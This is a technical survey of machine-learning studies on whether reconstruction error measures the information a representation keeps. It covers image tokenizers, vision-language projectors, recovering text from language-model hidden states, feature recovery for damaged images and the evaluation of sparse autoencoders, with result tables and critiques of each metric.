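Small variations often do matter in photographs. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained classifiers on reduced versions of the images in TinyImageNet, a labelled photograph collection. Accuracy was 45% when the images kept only the directions with the most variation, which explained 90% of the variance in the pixels, and 55% when they kept only the directions with the least, which explained 20%. Capturing the large variations reduces squared error the most, so an encoder trained to minimise that error learns the more useful small ones last.

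Small objects have the same problem because they cover few pixels. A face 20 pixels square takes up about 0.15% of an image 512 pixels square, so blurring it beyond recognition barely changes the average error. *TokBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that compress images into codes, therefore tests whether text stays legible and faces keep their identity after reconstruction, and groups the results by size. *InsightTok* (2026) uses this benchmark and reports the similarity of small faces separately from two overall measures of image quality. A face-recognition model measures the similarity, so the score reflects identity instead of pixel error.

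### What vision-language models lose between image and text

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured what information is lost in the projector, which connects the image encoder to the language model, in three open vision-language models. Each model starts with 576 vectors, one per image patch. LLaVA's projector converts each vector separately, Idefics2's condenses them into 64, and Qwen2.5-VL's merges each group of four, which leaves 144.

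One of their measures is neighbour overlap. For each image, they found the k most similar images in a collection, using the encoder's output, and then repeated the search with the projector's output. The overlap is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

overlap = (number of images in both lists)/k.

Across three sets of images, the average overlap was around half for LLaVA and Idefics2, and little more than a tenth for Qwen2.5-VL.

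Searches for images of the same species in a collection of bird photographs tested whether the change in neighbours did harm. Recall at 5 is the percentage of searches in which the five closest images include at least one of the same species.

| Model | Neighbour overlap (%) | Recall at 5 before projector | Recall at 5 after projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40 | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| Idefics2 | 39 | 30.8 | 25.3 |
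| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 11.7 | 26.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL kept by far the fewest neighbours, yet its recall more than doubled. By the data processing inequality, its projector can't have added information about the species, so it must have rearranged the existing information to put birds of the same species closer together. Li and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen's developers kept training the image encoder along with the rest of the model, whereas LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen.

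The size of the improvement also depends on how similarity is measured. The table uses the distance between vectors, but with the inner product, Qwen2.5-VL's recall rose only from 24.2 to 26.7, so the encoder's output already grouped the species fairly well.

Neighbour overlap measures how a representation arranges images, which can change without any loss of information. For example, multiplying one coordinate by 100 is reversible but can replace almost all of an image's neighbours. Like other distance-based measures, neighbour overlap can also miss a real loss if the lost coordinate varied very little. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a change in neighbours may reflect a difference between representations rather than a true loss.

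Their other measure is reconstruction. For each model, they trained a decoder to predict the encoder's original patch vectors from the projector's output, and recorded each patch's squared error. They then compared the models' captions for the quarter of images with the highest error and the quarter with the lowest. The table gives CIDEr caption scores (higher is better) on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

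| Model | Average reconstruction error | Caption score, highest-error images | Caption score, lowest-error images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.087 | 74.0 | 87.0 |
| Idefics2 | 0.796 | 40.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.069 | 12.5 | 13.6 |

The reconstruction error of each patch can show where in an image information was lost. Li and colleagues used photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people, with questions about them and a marked region containing each answer. LLaVA answered less accurately when error was high in the marked region, but not when it was high elsewhere. Idefics2 answered less accurately when error was high in either area, and Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy had no clear relation to error. When asked to read the fifth in a row of numbers in one photograph, LLaVA answered "18" instead of "8", and patches showing that number were among the ten with the highest error.

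These are correlations, and most are weak. A blurred or crowded patch may be hard both to reconstruct and to answer questions about, even if the projector loses nothing.

High error may also come from the decoder, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They had normalised the vectors, so a decoder that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1. The decoder for Qwen2.5-VL had an error of 1.069 on all five datasets, which suggests it learned almost nothing. Yet Qwen2.5-VL's projector outputs 70% as many numbers as it takes in, compared with 40% for Idefics2, so it had more room to keep the information. The type of decoder also affected the error. On the same LLaVA representations, a transformer decoder had an error of 0.24 and a simple three-layer network only 0.05. The decoders for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL were both transformers, so their errors can't be compared fairly with LLaVA's.

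### Rebuilding text from language models

With text, a researcher can count how many tokens a decoder recovers correctly. Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, propose this as a way to compare language models without choosing tasks. They convert the share of tokens recovered, p, into bits with a version of Fano's inequality in which every token in a vocabulary of size V is a class:

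average information per token ≥ p·log₂(V − 1) − h(p).

If all tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 were equally common, recovering 80% of a text's tokens would guarantee that the representation retains at least 11.8 bits per token. But if a single token made up 80% of the text, a decoder could reach the same score by always guessing that token, without using the representation. Adding up the bits for a whole sentence also requires a correction, because neighbouring words can be partly predicted from each other.

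Wang and colleagues trained a linear decoder to recover tokens from each of seven models, using encyclopedia text, and tested it on other kinds of text. They measured recovery with F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of true tokens recovered. On news articles, the two encoder-only models, in which each token's vector can draw on words both before and after it, had F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.89. The five decoder-only models, which use only earlier words, scored between 0.71 and 0.82. In the decoder-only models, recovery improved through the earlier layers and then declined, which Wang and colleagues call forgetting.

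This is probably a difference in how easily a linear decoder can recover the tokens. Decoder-only models almost surely map different prompts to different hidden states, so they need not have lost any information about the prompt. Their last layers help predict the next token, which may make the current token harder to recover.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, set a much harder test, in which a decoder had to rebuild the entire text from the last token's final hidden state alone. Badger froze each language model and trained a new decoder, usually of the same size and design. The table shows the percentage of tokens recovered from texts of 512 tokens. A masked mixer is an alternative to the transformer that doesn't use attention.

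| How the encoder was trained | Transformer | Masked mixer |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| To predict the next token | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| To rebuild its input, new decoder | 33.5 | 77.0 |
| To rebuild its input, original decoder | 43.3 | 91.8 |

Training on next-token prediction barely improved recovery, and much larger models did little better. With Llama 3.1, which has about a billion parameters, recovery was 34.8% for texts of 16 tokens but only 5.3% for texts of 512 tokens.

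Badger concludes that language models retain little of their input in this vector, because predicting the next word usually requires only a few of the earlier ones. It counts information as retained only if a decoder can learn to recover it with limited computing, about 96 hours on one older graphics processor. The conclusion is therefore about what is practical to recover, and it does not contradict the proof that the last state almost surely identifies the whole prompt.

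In the last two rows of the table, the new decoder missed 10 to 15 percentage points of what the original decoder could recover, so decoder failure explains some of the loss. It could explain more for ordinary language models, because they aren't trained to make their states easy to decode.

Badger also reports an entropy ratio, which is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's log loss to the loss from giving every token the same probability. Badger treats this as the fraction of the input's information that the vector contains. But a transformer with random weights scored 0.26, and one trained on next-token prediction scored only 0.31. A decoder that ignored the vector and learned only which tokens are common would also score above zero, so the ratio needs to be compared with that decoder's score.

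In another experiment, Badger built models that replace each block of 256 earlier tokens with a single vector. A model trained only to predict the next token did so correctly 43.2% of the time and reproduced 43.7% of the tokens when asked to copy a passage. Training on copying as well raised copying accuracy to 86.1%, while next-token accuracy fell only to 42.1%. The model that copied better would have looked slightly worse if judged by next-token accuracy alone.

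### Better reconstruction, similar task results

If reconstruction error tracked useful information, reducing the error should improve performance. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, tested this with blurred, noisy, compressed, and over- or underexposed images. They trained a recovery module to convert an encoder's features for a damaged image into those for the clean one. A small network, the readout, passed the result to a frozen language model, which answered questions.

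The table shows one recovery module at five stages of training. GQA contains general questions about images, and POPE contains questions about whether particular objects are present.

| Stage | Squared error (thousandths) | GQA (%) | POPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 1.885 | 58.99 | 82.42 |
| 1 | 1.894 | 58.93 | 82.27 |
| 2 | 1.886 | 59.14 | 82.40 |
| 3 | 1.887 | 59.16 | 82.30 |
| 4 | 1.871 | 59.05 | 82.34 |
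| 5 | 1.864 | 59.09 | 82.37 |

The lowest error did not give the best result on either test. But this is weak evidence, because the error changed by less than 2% and the GQA scores by less than a quarter of a point. In the main experiments, changing the random seed could move GQA scores by about as much.

On a sample of GQA images, a module trained for the question-answering tasks made the features nearly twelve times worse by squared error, yet GQA accuracy fell only from 58.99% to 58.82%, which is within the margin of error. Accuracy on a counting test fell further, from 54.0% to 49.0%. When Zhu and colleagues retrained the readout on the module's output, accuracy rose to 59.7% on GQA and 54.7% on the counting test. The features therefore still contained the information needed to do as well as before, even though they had moved far from the originals.

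Retraining the readout helped in 33 of 36 combinations of model and test. Some of this gain came from more training, since on GQA, retraining on clean images alone produced over half of it. Once the readout had adapted, the recovery module was of little use, beating retraining directly on the damaged features in only 10 of the 36 combinations. The module receives only the damaged features, so it can't restore image details those features have lost.

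### Scoring sparse autoencoders

Reconstruction is also the standard way to judge sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret language models. A model's activations at a given layer form a vector, x, in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder rewrites x as a much longer list of features, h, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂.

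ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on active features. Some versions, such as TopK, instead keep only the k largest features. Ideally, each feature matches one concept people can understand.

Besides squared error, researchers report the loss recovered. They replace x with x̂ inside the language model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. With L for the model's log loss,

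loss recovered = (L with zeros − L with x̂)/(L with zeros − L with x).

Suppose the model's loss is 3 nats normally, 3.4 when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and 11 when zeros replace them. The loss recovered is then 7.6/8, or 95%, even though a 0.4-nat increase in loss is a substantial drop in performance. The percentage is high because replacing the activations with zeros does so much damage. Loss recovered is also a downstream score, since it counts only information that the rest of the model uses to predict text.

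*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures, including how well a probe can detect a concept from a few features. Autoencoders with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested groups of features that must each reconstruct the input, reconstructed it less well than TopK autoencoders but did best on several tests of detecting and separating concepts. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), a new design improved reconstruction but left average probe accuracy over eight tasks almost the same, at 93.71% compared with 93.69%.

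Some of this disagreement may come from noise in the task-based scores. Chanin (2026) audited six of the tests in SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Two of them, which delete features and measure the effect on probes, could give an autoencoder worse scores the longer it trained. None of the six distinguished autoencoders as clearly as squared error did. The measures ranked very different autoencoders in moderately similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.44. For similar autoencoders, the average correlation was only 0.08, so a small difference on one test is weak evidence that one autoencoder is better than another.

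Artificial data avoid this problem because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features and again found that Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the activations better by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

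Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found an even larger gap. On artificial data with 3,200 features, some much more common than others, four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. On a real language model, autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values explained 79% of the variance, against 85% with normal training. They did about as well as normally trained ones on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). Neither reconstruction nor these task-based scores can therefore confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. An autoencoder that hasn't found them may still retain the information in a combination of poorly matched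 features.

The features also need to be distinguishable from one another. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this property stability and score it from 0 to 100. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, a TopK autoencoder explained 89% of the variance but scored 39 for stability, while a ReLU autoencoder explained 75% and scored 86. Their own design did best on both measures, explaining 97% and scoring nearly 100, so explaining more variance need not reduce stability.

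Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active features but preserve different information for a linear probe. In the simplest example, the activations have two coordinates. One reconstruction distorts the first coordinate and the other distorts the second by the same amount, so each is better for predicting a different target.

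Deshpande then trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with an extra objective, which was to keep the predictions of linear probes fitted to the reconstruction similar to those of probes fitted to the original activations. Across three pairs of autoencoders, this reduced the difference in predictions by about 11%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. For randomly chosen targets, the new method was clearly better about two thirds of the time and clearly worse about a tenth. It also made GPT-2 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at completing sentences with the right person's name, perhaps because the rest of the model, unlike the probes, could not adapt to the new reconstructions.
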